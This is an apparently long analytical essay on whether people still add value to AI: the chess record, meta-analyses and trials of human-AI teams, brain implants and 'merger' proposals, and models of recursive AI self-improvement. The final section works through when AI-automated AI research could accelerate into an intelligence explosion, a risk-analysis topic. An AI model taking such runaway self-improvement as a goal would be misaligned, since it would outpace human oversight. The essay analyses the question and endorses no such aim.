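Chess offers the longest record of people teaming up with strong machines. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, while he was world champion. He then promoted Advanced Chess, in which both players may consult a computer. In June 1998 he played the first such match, a 3–3 draw with Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. In a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, Kasparov explained that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to measure anything precisely, but his explanation fits the requirement that partners err on different cases, since a computer that prevents tactical oversights helps less when the player makes few of them.

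In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that any combination of people and computers could enter. Several grandmasters competed with computer help, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. Garry Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in directing the computers' analysis. He concluded that weak players with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer alone, and even strong players who had a machine but a worse method.

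This result, often cited as proof that human-machine teams beat machines, came from a single tournament, at a time when the best programs were not yet far ahead of the best players. The winners had little chess knowledge by the standards of the field, but they apparently knew how to question the machines and which output to rely on.

Computers have since become much stronger than the world champion, as a Spectator Australia column on drawn games notes. The nearest thing to freestyle chess today is correspondence chess, in which players may use computers freely and think about a move for days or weeks. It used to produce clear winners. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes how its author won the North American Invitational as late as 1996 with nine more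 wins than losses, when the programs on sale were too weak to matter. He was chagrined when he analysed those old games with modern programs.

Draws have become a problem for organisers at the top level of correspondence chess. *ICCF tries to value draws*, an online forum discussion from November 2025, discusses an International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) tournament for highly rated players. Its games begin from set openings like those used in computer championships, where organisers choose risky, unbalanced positions to avoid draws. One contributor says every game would otherwise be a draw. A forum comment is weak evidence for the exact rate, but the tournament itself suggests that the federation also sees a problem.

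A draw doesn't show what the person contributed, because the computer might have drawn without help or the player's judgement might have avoided a loss. To find out which, teams would have to play many games against unassisted computers with the same equipment and thinking time. Without such matches, correspondence results can show at most that good players with good computers rarely gain enough from their own judgement to beat each other. In 2005, by contrast, people could win a tournament through the way they used their machines. Chess has therefore come close to the performance threshold within about twenty years, and may have crossed it.

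### What experiments find on average

The figures for hotel reviews and birds come from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A *g* of 0.5 means that one group's average was half a standard deviation higher.

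People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of ten points, the average team would score about two points below its better member.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the teams. The researchers identified whether the person or the machine was better after seeing the results, whereas a manager may have to guess beforehand. Choosing the winner afterwards also favours it slightly, since luck may have helped it win. Still, the result means that simply pairing a person with a machine does not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone.

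The average also covers large differences:

| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than the AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, participants chose from a fixed set of options, such as "fake" or "genuine". In a creation task, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally between person and machine, with the person supplying an idea and the machine filling in routine details. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not significant on its own. Its interval includes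 zero, and only 34 of the 370 measurements concerned such tasks.

In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration, Tong (2026) calls the creation results "unambiguously positive", which goes beyond the evidence. Tong is more persuasive on why decision teams fail, drawing on a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made predictions with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The participants could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better.

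Some people distrust a good algorithm and override it too often, which raises *f*. Others defer to it even when it is wrong, which lowers *d*. Tong also cites work by Andreas Fügener and colleagues suggesting that people who work with an AI can lose knowledge that the AI lacks. They then increasingly make the same mistakes as the machine, so comparing answers helps less.

Tong proposes that people work with an AI so closely that its suggestions come to feel like their own intuitions, so that they no longer face the difficult question of when to trust it. But someone who experiences a wrong suggestion as their own idea has less reason to question it. Closer integration might make the pair faster and more fluent, but it could also keep people from catching errors by comparing the AI's suggestions with their own judgment.

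Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, with 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The confidence intervals for this shortfall and the earlier one of 0.23 overlap, so the difference isn't good evidence that teams have got worse. Without eight outlying experiments, the newer shortfall shrinks to 0.20.

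Only 54 experiments in the new analysis tested the AI alone, while 451 compared people with and without it. Most of this research has therefore examined whether AI helps people, not whether people help the AI. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers call this finding exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

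AI agents did nearly all the work of the new analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% on full papers. Nobody yet knows *d* and *f* for this project, which is itself a case of people checking a machine.

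### Doctors and programmers

A trial of medical diagnosis shows that a team can fail to make good use of a capable machine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written descriptions of patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources, and the other half had only the normal sources. The researchers scored the diagnoses, the reasoning behind them and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

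The doctors had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them. This may be because they had no training in how to question the system, whereas the researchers had written careful instructions for the test of GPT-4 alone. The test also began after someone had done much of a doctor's work by talking to the patient, examining them and deciding which facts to include in the description.

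*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI in real programming work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

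In a study by Becker and colleagues, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They knew their projects so well that the AI had little to offer them, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The researchers expected better results on new projects and unfamiliar code, and they did not conclude that AI slows programmers in general.

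A follow-up with newer tools began in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some people refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most, and the true saving is probably larger.

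Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has become more useful to the people who work with it. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those working with the newer model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. METR publishes such notes with less review than its papers. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, but the first trial showed that developers' impressions of this kind can be unreliable.

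The performance threshold concerns what a person adds to a machine, but these studies measure what a machine adds to a person, and one doesn't determine the other. A machine could double a programmer's speed and still depend on them completely. At the time of the first trial, agents running without help could often write the core of a solution, but they left out documentation and tests that the projects required. The developers could still add these, even though working with AI slowed them down.

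People are also still needed to turn additional code into finished software. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that AI increased developers' code output by 30%, with no statistically significant rise in completed software. Average review time went from about 7 days to 10.5, and the AI-written code needed substantially more correction. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newest systems, on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

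### Would better teamwork change the result?

Defenders of partnership can reply that many of these teams never had a fair chance. The experimenters often asked untrained people to make decisions with an unfamiliar system. Cramton and Stephen won because of how they worked with their computers, so perhaps doctors and programmers also need time to develop a method.

Some evidence supports this. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the machine in advance. Those teams did slightly better than the better of the two working alone, though with so few experiments the gain could be due to chance. The example of the flagged cases shows why such a division might work. The checker reviews the cases where the machine is weak and leaves alone the answers she would mostly make worse.

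Other attempts to improve teamwork have done less. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing people how confident the AI was or explaining its answers. The 2026 analysis linked explanations to better human performance, but the comparison was with people working alone. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers who had used the main tool before about as much as it slowed the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use, though longer training might still help.

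Even good training has to improve as the machine does. When the machine's accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, the ratio a checker needs rises from 19 to 99, so she would have to become about five times better at telling errors from correct answers to stay useful on every case. Better design can delay the performance threshold, perhaps for a long time in work that is easy to divide, but it can't guarantee that people will always do some part of the work better.

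### Ability or authority

Another reply is that experiments with fixed answers leave out the most important human contributions, because someone has already chosen the question, decided what counts as a good answer and accepted responsibility for the result. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded tasks that a person and a machine can do only together, because these have no solo score to compare.

Choosing a problem is partly a matter of ability. A good researcher notices which questions are likely to be fruitful, and later results can show whether she was right. According to a Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), staff at OpenAI still think they are better at this than their AI agents, but one of them doubted that the advantage would last. If machines come to choose more fruitful problems than people do, this contribution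 will reach the performance threshold like any other.

People choose problems partly because they care about the answers, and a machine's greater ability doesn't settle what they should care about. For example, a patient may have to choose between a treatment that offers a longer life and one with fewer side effects. A machine may predict the effects of both much better than she can, and might even predict which one she will choose. She is still entitled to decide, because it is her life and the choice depends on what she wants from it.

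Accountability, which Shneiderman listed alongside human skills, doesn't require people to be better than the machine either. A hospital can require a doctor to sign every diagnosis even if the software is more accurate than any doctor. Patients then know whom to complain to, and the doctor has a reason to be careful, but the signature doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

Exercising authority still requires some ability. The patient has to understand the choice, and the doctor needs enough time and information to refuse to sign. The Patriot crews had formal authority without that information. An institution that puts people in this position can blame them for errors they had no realistic way to prevent. But exercising authority takes less ability than improving the machine's answers. For example, a patient can sensibly refuse an operation without knowing how to perform it.

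The partnership view claims that people improve the results and that they stay in charge, but one claim can be true without the other. People could stay in charge after they stop improving the results, though the loss in accuracy would then depend on how they used their authority. The checker in the table lowers accuracy from 99% to 94.6% if she reviews every answer. If she decides only what the machine is for and when to stop using it, she avoids that loss but no longer catches any of its individual mistakes.

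## Joining brains to computers

Supporters of merger accept that unaided people may one day have little to add to a machine's work, so they propose to upgrade people. They argue that machines will outpace the unaided human mind. In their view, the main obstacle to keeping up is the slow connection between brain and computer, because people have to type or say whatever they want a machine to know. With a faster connection, they conclude, people could keep up with machines and stay in charge of them.

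Ray Kurzweil described the most ambitious version of joining brains to computers in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to link its neurons to computers, after which the machine part of human thinking would outgrow the biological part. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that in September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants to build a brain interface from inhaled nanoparticles.

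Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, is mainly concerned with the speed of the connection between people and computers. In a remark quoted in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), he said people have "a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. *Humanity's Next Leap*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, stresses control instead, arguing that it is hard to imagine people keeping their collective grasp on the world without a faster fusion of human and machine.

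Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave another reason in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team. Otherwise, people might serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media feeds were steering what people did and felt. He wrote that it could continue through electrodes or close friendship with a chatbot. Hudson (2017) replied in *We're not in the merge* that it had not begun, and that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring people along.

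Merging with a computer through a brain implant is very different from merging with one through a chatbot. An implant is supposed to speed up communication between brain and computer, while someone who relies on a chatbot all day still types and reads at the usual speed. Measurements of implants can therefore test Musk's argument but are of little use in testing Altman's.

### What an implant does

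Most current implants help people with paralysis. A surgeon places electrodes in or on a part of the brain that controls movement, and the person tries to make a movement, such as bending a paralyzed finger. Neurons in that area still fire, and the electrodes pick up their electrical activity. A program called a decoder, trained on examples in which the intended movement was known, estimates what the person is trying to do. The computer then moves a cursor, types a letter or speaks a word, and the person watches the result and corrects it.

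In a typing system from BrainGate, a US research collaboration, users attempt 30 different finger movements, and a decoder matches each to a key on a standard keyboard, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*. A language model then corrects the text by predicting what the user probably meant. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) says that calibrating the system took as few as 30 sentences.

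Some devices also send signals back by stimulating the brain. In a 2021 experiment by Sharlene Flesher and colleagues, a man with paralysis controlled a robotic arm through an implant. When stimulation gave him a sense of touch from the robot's hand, the median time he needed to grasp and move an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10.

### How fast people communicate through implants

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, offer a way to compare these devices with ordinary typing and speech. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, the amount in one yes-or-no answer. At five characters per word, dividing a speed in words per minute by 12 gives bits per second.

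The faster of BrainGate's two typists reached 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of words wrong. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, this participant had a spinal cord injury and could still speak, while the slower one had the nerve disease ALS and could not. Neuralink claims up to 40 words a minute for typing with imagined finger movements.

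Speech implants are faster but often less accurate. In 2023 a Stanford team reported 62 words a minute, with 23.8% of words wrong, according to the blog Live in the Future. A San Francisco team reported 78 words a minute that year, with about a quarter wrong. A year later, a system at the University of California, Davis got only 2.5% of words wrong, but its user conversed at about 32 words a minute. Each of these results came from one patient.

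| Method | Words per minute | Words wrong | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing, better user | 22 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, company's best | 40 | – | 3.3 |
| Speech implant, Davis | 32 | 2.5% | 2.7 |
| Speech implant, Stanford | 62 | 23.8% | 5.2 |
| Speech implant, San Francisco | 78 | about 25% | 6.5 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | – | 10 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | – | 13 |

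The last column ignores errors, so it flatters the two fastest implants. Even so, none of them matches a skilled typist.

Cursor control comes closer to normal performance. On a grid of 1,024 squares, each correct choice conveys 10 bits, so picking one correct square per second transmits 10 bits a second. Three patients in a 2017 Stanford study managed between 1.4 and 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says that able-bodied people with a mouse average 8 to 10, and that one of its users passed 10 within his first week. Accounts of its other good results differ. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several participants exceeded the mouse range, whereas Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that they reached it.

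Researchers measure cursor control in different ways. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) uses a formula based on a target's distance and size. It gives the mouse about 5 to 6 bits a second and Brainfingers, a device worn on the head without surgery, less than 0.5. Neuralink's score of 10 can't be compared directly with these figures, so it doesn't show that the implant is twice as fast as a mouse.

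### Neuralink and Merge Labs in late 2026

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start LINK, a pivotal trial, which is designed to produce the evidence for a marketing application. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reports that the trial will enrol people with ALS. More than 30 people had received the company's implant by then, up from 21 in January. The FDA has not approved the implant itself. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) notes that the announcement did not say how many people the trial would include or how long it would last.

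The hardware has improved since the first operation in 2024, when some of the electrode threads pulled out of the patient's brain. Musk said 10–15% of that implant was working. Neuralink says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after the company changed its methods, and that the device has caused no serious adverse events. A pivotal trial should provide a more demanding test. A separate trial, VOICE, aims to restore speech at 140 words a minute, which is roughly the pace of conversation and almost 12 bits a second.

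Adding electrodes causes more damage, because every thread displaces some brain tissue. A patent granted to Neuralink on 17 November describes a possible way to avoid this, though a patent doesn't show that the method works in people. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), surgeons would lay lab-grown neurons on the surface of the brain, and the neurons would grow into it. The device would read these neurons with a camera or electrodes and send signals to them with light.

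Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is at a much earlier stage. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* reports that the company raised $252 million in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI, and plans to use ultrasound instead of electrodes. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch, says that a commercial product may take years or even decades, and that Altman once said he would not have anything implanted in his head.

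### Where the bottleneck is

Implants may soon let people with paralysis communicate about as fast as anyone else. But supporters of merger want healthy people to communicate far faster than anyone does today. That is possible only if the brain has much more to send than the hands and mouth can convey.

Zheng and Meister argue that it does not. They collected measurements of human performance from almost a century of research and found that people take in information, decide and act at about 10 bits a second, although the senses gather around a billion. The figure for a skilled typist might reflect slow fingers, so they looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate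 of 11.8 bits a second. Such competitors spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it, whereas looking should be much faster if hands were the bottleneck.

A laboratory experiment also places the limit inside the brain. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a visual display was and how briefly people saw it. They used the point at which accuracy broke down to estimate that the mental process for selecting what to attend to handles only 3 to 4 bits a second.

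"About 10 bits a second" describes Zheng and Meister's data only loosely. Their estimates range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. The estimate for speech is 39 but for listening to English it is 13, largely because the two allow for different amounts of predictability. Even 50 bits a second is a small fraction of the speed that merger needs.

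Social Capital, an investment firm, concludes from the same number that people need an upgrade. It compares the brain to a fibre-optic line that can reply only through a 1990s modem. That comparison is accurate only if people form finished thoughts faster than they can express them. Zheng and Meister think this is an illusion, which they name after Musk. People could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so they feel as if they could have them all at once, but they have them one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second and could just as well use a telephone.

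Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted in the *New York Times* by Zimmer (2024), noted that this case leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright or help them recover from a stumble, which would raise the total enormously. But he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and those are the tasks that matter for directing a machine.

Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, accepts that people make decisions at a low rate but still wants high-bandwidth connections. His paper *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the plate is only a few characters long. He also argues that people want to see a landscape rather than hear a description of it, and to move their own limbs rather than have an AI do it for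 them. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't suggest that anyone would think faster with one. Nor does Paradromics' benchmark of more than 200 bits a second, which measures how much information the device collects.

The most serious objection is that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that nobody has been able to measure. Jiang doubts that it is much faster, partly because brains evolved to control bodies. As mammals evolved, brain volume grew several thousandfold while the frequencies of the main brain rhythms hardly changed. But no one has found the cause of the 10-bit limit, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge, so they can't rule out that an implant could lift it.

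Future implants will test the two predictions directly. As the number of electrodes grows, users' communication rates should keep climbing well past those of a mouse or the human voice if Musk is right, but level off near them if Zheng and Meister are right. Present devices are only now reaching the rates at which the predictions differ.

A better connection would still help many people a little. Someone who types 40 words a minute produces about 3.3 bits a second and could triple that before reaching the typist's 10. Speaking to the computer gives a similar gain without surgery.

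### Bostrom's doubts and the replies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion a decade earlier, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought the risk of infection, bleeding and shifting electrodes would deter most healthy people from implants, since they could get nearly all the benefits from devices outside the body. The optic nerve can already carry up to about 100 million bits a second by Zheng and Meister's estimate, ten million times as much as a person acts on. Bostrom argued that human intelligence depends on how fast the brain can make sense of data, so delivering more data would not help much.

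One reply is that the brain might adapt over years, as a baby's brain learns to interpret signals from the eyes. Bostrom answered that if the brain could learn to read a new stream of data, engineers might as well put the data on a screen for the eyes to read. His answer deals only with input, and brains do adapt to output devices. According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink users at first move the cursor by trying to move a hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about the hand. So far, though, they are only about as fast as someone using a mouse.

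Adaptation also takes practice, which limits the hope of loading skills straight into the brain. In Jiang's example, a pattern copied from a pianist's brain would have to suit the learner's own hands, muscles and hearing. Stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could one day write facts into memory.

Another reply is that AI could do the slow work of reasoning and pass only its conclusions to the brain, in which case 10 bits a second might be enough. But phones and computers already work this way, so the brain connection would add little. And if the person had to understand the reasoning before acting on it, she would be the slow step that Amdahl's calculation describes.

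### If the machine does most of the thinking

If someone accepts an AI's conclusions without following the reasoning, a defender of merger could say that she is still in charge because the AI has become part of her mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers provided the basis for such a claim in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as another visitor recalls it from memory. He always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook holds some of his beliefs, even though it is outside his head.

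On this view, it makes no difference whether the AI is in an implant or a phone, which supports Altman's idea that merger can happen without surgery. But unlike Otto's notebook, an AI reaches conclusions its user has never considered. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a person must have accepted information earlier for it to count as her belief. If not, almost any source she trusts automatically might count as part of her mind, including one that somebody else designed to influence her. Nobody else edits Otto's notebook, but a company can update its AI whenever it likes, and a user who trusts it automatically is unlikely to notice new errors. She would need control over those updates before the AI's decisions could reasonably count as hers.

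An implant that predicts what its user wants to say raises the same difficulty. A word may be active in the language areas of her brain while she is still choosing between several, so Jiang argues that she must confirm what the device decodes before it counts as her statement. Better predictions make confirming easier, but they also reduce her contribution. If an AI drafts four 200-word replies to an email and she picks one in five seconds, she sends text at 2,400 words a minute, twenty times as fast as a skilled typist. Her speed in words would no longer show that she was keeping up, because her choice supplies only 2 bits of information.

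An order to stop takes only one bit of information, but it may matter more than everything else a person says that day. People can therefore be in charge of a much faster machine without an implant, provided they understand enough to know when to give the order. If the brain limits that understanding, a higher-bandwidth connection to the machine would not provide it.

### Replacing the brain

If the limit lies in the brain, the most direct way to remove it is to replace the brain. Bostrom discussed whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. The emulation would then think faster on faster hardware. No one can emulate a human brain this way. Bostrom treated emulation and implants as separate routes to superintelligence. In Kurzweil's version, machine parts gradually take over a person's thinking.

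Susan Schneider, a philosopher, doubts that a person would survive either uploading or the gradual replacement of the brain with chips. In *Artificial You* (2019) she examined Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern of information, which can continue in a different material. If a scan left the original brain unharmed, the woman in the scanner and the program would share a pattern, but she would not have moved into the computer. If she died the next day, the program's survival would not save her. Gradual replacement never produces two candidates for the original person at once, but it may change the pattern so much that the original person is gone, and there is no obvious point at which to stop. No one knows whether a chip can support conscious experience. Schneider suggested testing this in patients who receive chips for medical reasons, by checking whether they lose some part of their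 experience when a chip takes over from brain tissue.

Chalmers has given a reason to worry less that replacing neurons with chips would make a person's experience fade. If surgeons replaced her neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job, she would behave as before throughout. So even if her experience were fading, she would still sincerely insist that it was as vivid as ever. He finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience. The argument covers replacements that preserve how the brain works, and perhaps copies that do the same things faster. It is much less reassuring about a brain that engineers have redesigned to keep up with AI, because they would have deliberately changed how the person thinks.

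## When self-improvement would run away and when it would fade

Machines that design better machines would not have to wait for human brains. I. J. Good described this process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He welcomed the prospect, and began the article by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

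In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) split the argument into three premises, each assuming that nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. The first is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second is that AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon afterwards. This depends on how the first AI is built, because engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm, but copying a human brain more exactly would not make the copy more intelligent. The third is that this AI will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

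Good's reasoning is meant to support the last premise. It depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could be false. In one of Chalmers's examples, a machine 10% more intelligent than its maker designs a successor that is only 5% better, which designs one that is 2.5% better, and so on. The improvements continue forever, but no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original maker.

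Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expected a 10% gain in ability to bring breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He suggested that Alan Turing's advantage in design ability over an average person was relatively small, but enough for him to design a computer when an average person would design nothing important. The example shows that a somewhat better designer can produce a far more useful machine. But Turing's computers could not design anything, so the example provides little evidence about whether gains pass from one generation of designers to the next.

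The time between improvements matters as well as their size. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a short version in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once AI does the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and the speed would become infinite within four years.

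This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one takes twice as much thought as the last, the faster researchers still need two years for each doubling, and progress is steady. If each one takes three times as much, the waits grow from two years to three and then four and a half. AI keeps improving AI in all of these cases, but progress speeds up only when the work per doubling grows more slowly than the researchers' speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of Good and adds that research may also run short of something that AI researchers can't supply, such as chips or data.

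### The condition for acceleration

Economists have long used a simple equation for how research produces progress. Let *A* be software efficiency, or how much AI a given amount of computing can provide, and let *R* be research effort. Then:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The number β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast each time efficiency doubles. The constant *c* sets the overall pace.

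When people do the research, a positive β means that steady progress requires ever more researchers. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. But suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in step with *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives:

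growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

The growth rate now rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort, which is enough for *r* further doublings of efficiency.

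Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The waits then depend on *r*:

| Return to research (*r*) | 2nd doubling (months) | 3rd doubling (months) | 10th doubling (months) | Time for all ten (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 57.1 | 24.6 |

At *r* = 1.25, each doubling takes 1.74 times as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers finish it in 87% of the time. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work, so twice as many researchers take 19% longer.

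Progress that fades can still be fast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that once AI can do all of AI research, companies could soon run vastly more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If this one-off jump cut the time for the first doubling of software efficiency from 12 months to one, ten doublings would take just over two years even at *r* = 0.8, and software would become about 1,000 times as efficient.

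### Why the model's infinity is not a forecast

At *r* = 1.25, the waits shrink so quickly that even an endless series of them adds up to only about 93 months. Taken literally, the equation makes software infinitely efficient by then. No program can do useful work without any computing, so the date is only a limit on how long the equation can stay accurate.

Chalmers accepted that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence. But he thought human thinking was unlikely to be close to the physical limits, so an intelligence explosion might continue well beyond the human level before it stopped. His argument requires only enough successive improvements to make machines far more intelligent than people, not endless acceleration.

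Progress could also slow well short of any physical limit, because AI will probably improve some parts of the software more easily than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts". If training a model involves two processes that need equal amounts of computing and AI improves only one, the total computing needed can never fall below half the original amount, just as human review limited the speed of the job in Amdahl's calculation. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency.

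The spurts are most likely in work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster. Testing a new model design takes far more resources.

### Estimates of the return to research

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every six months and research effort every nine, *r* is 1.5.

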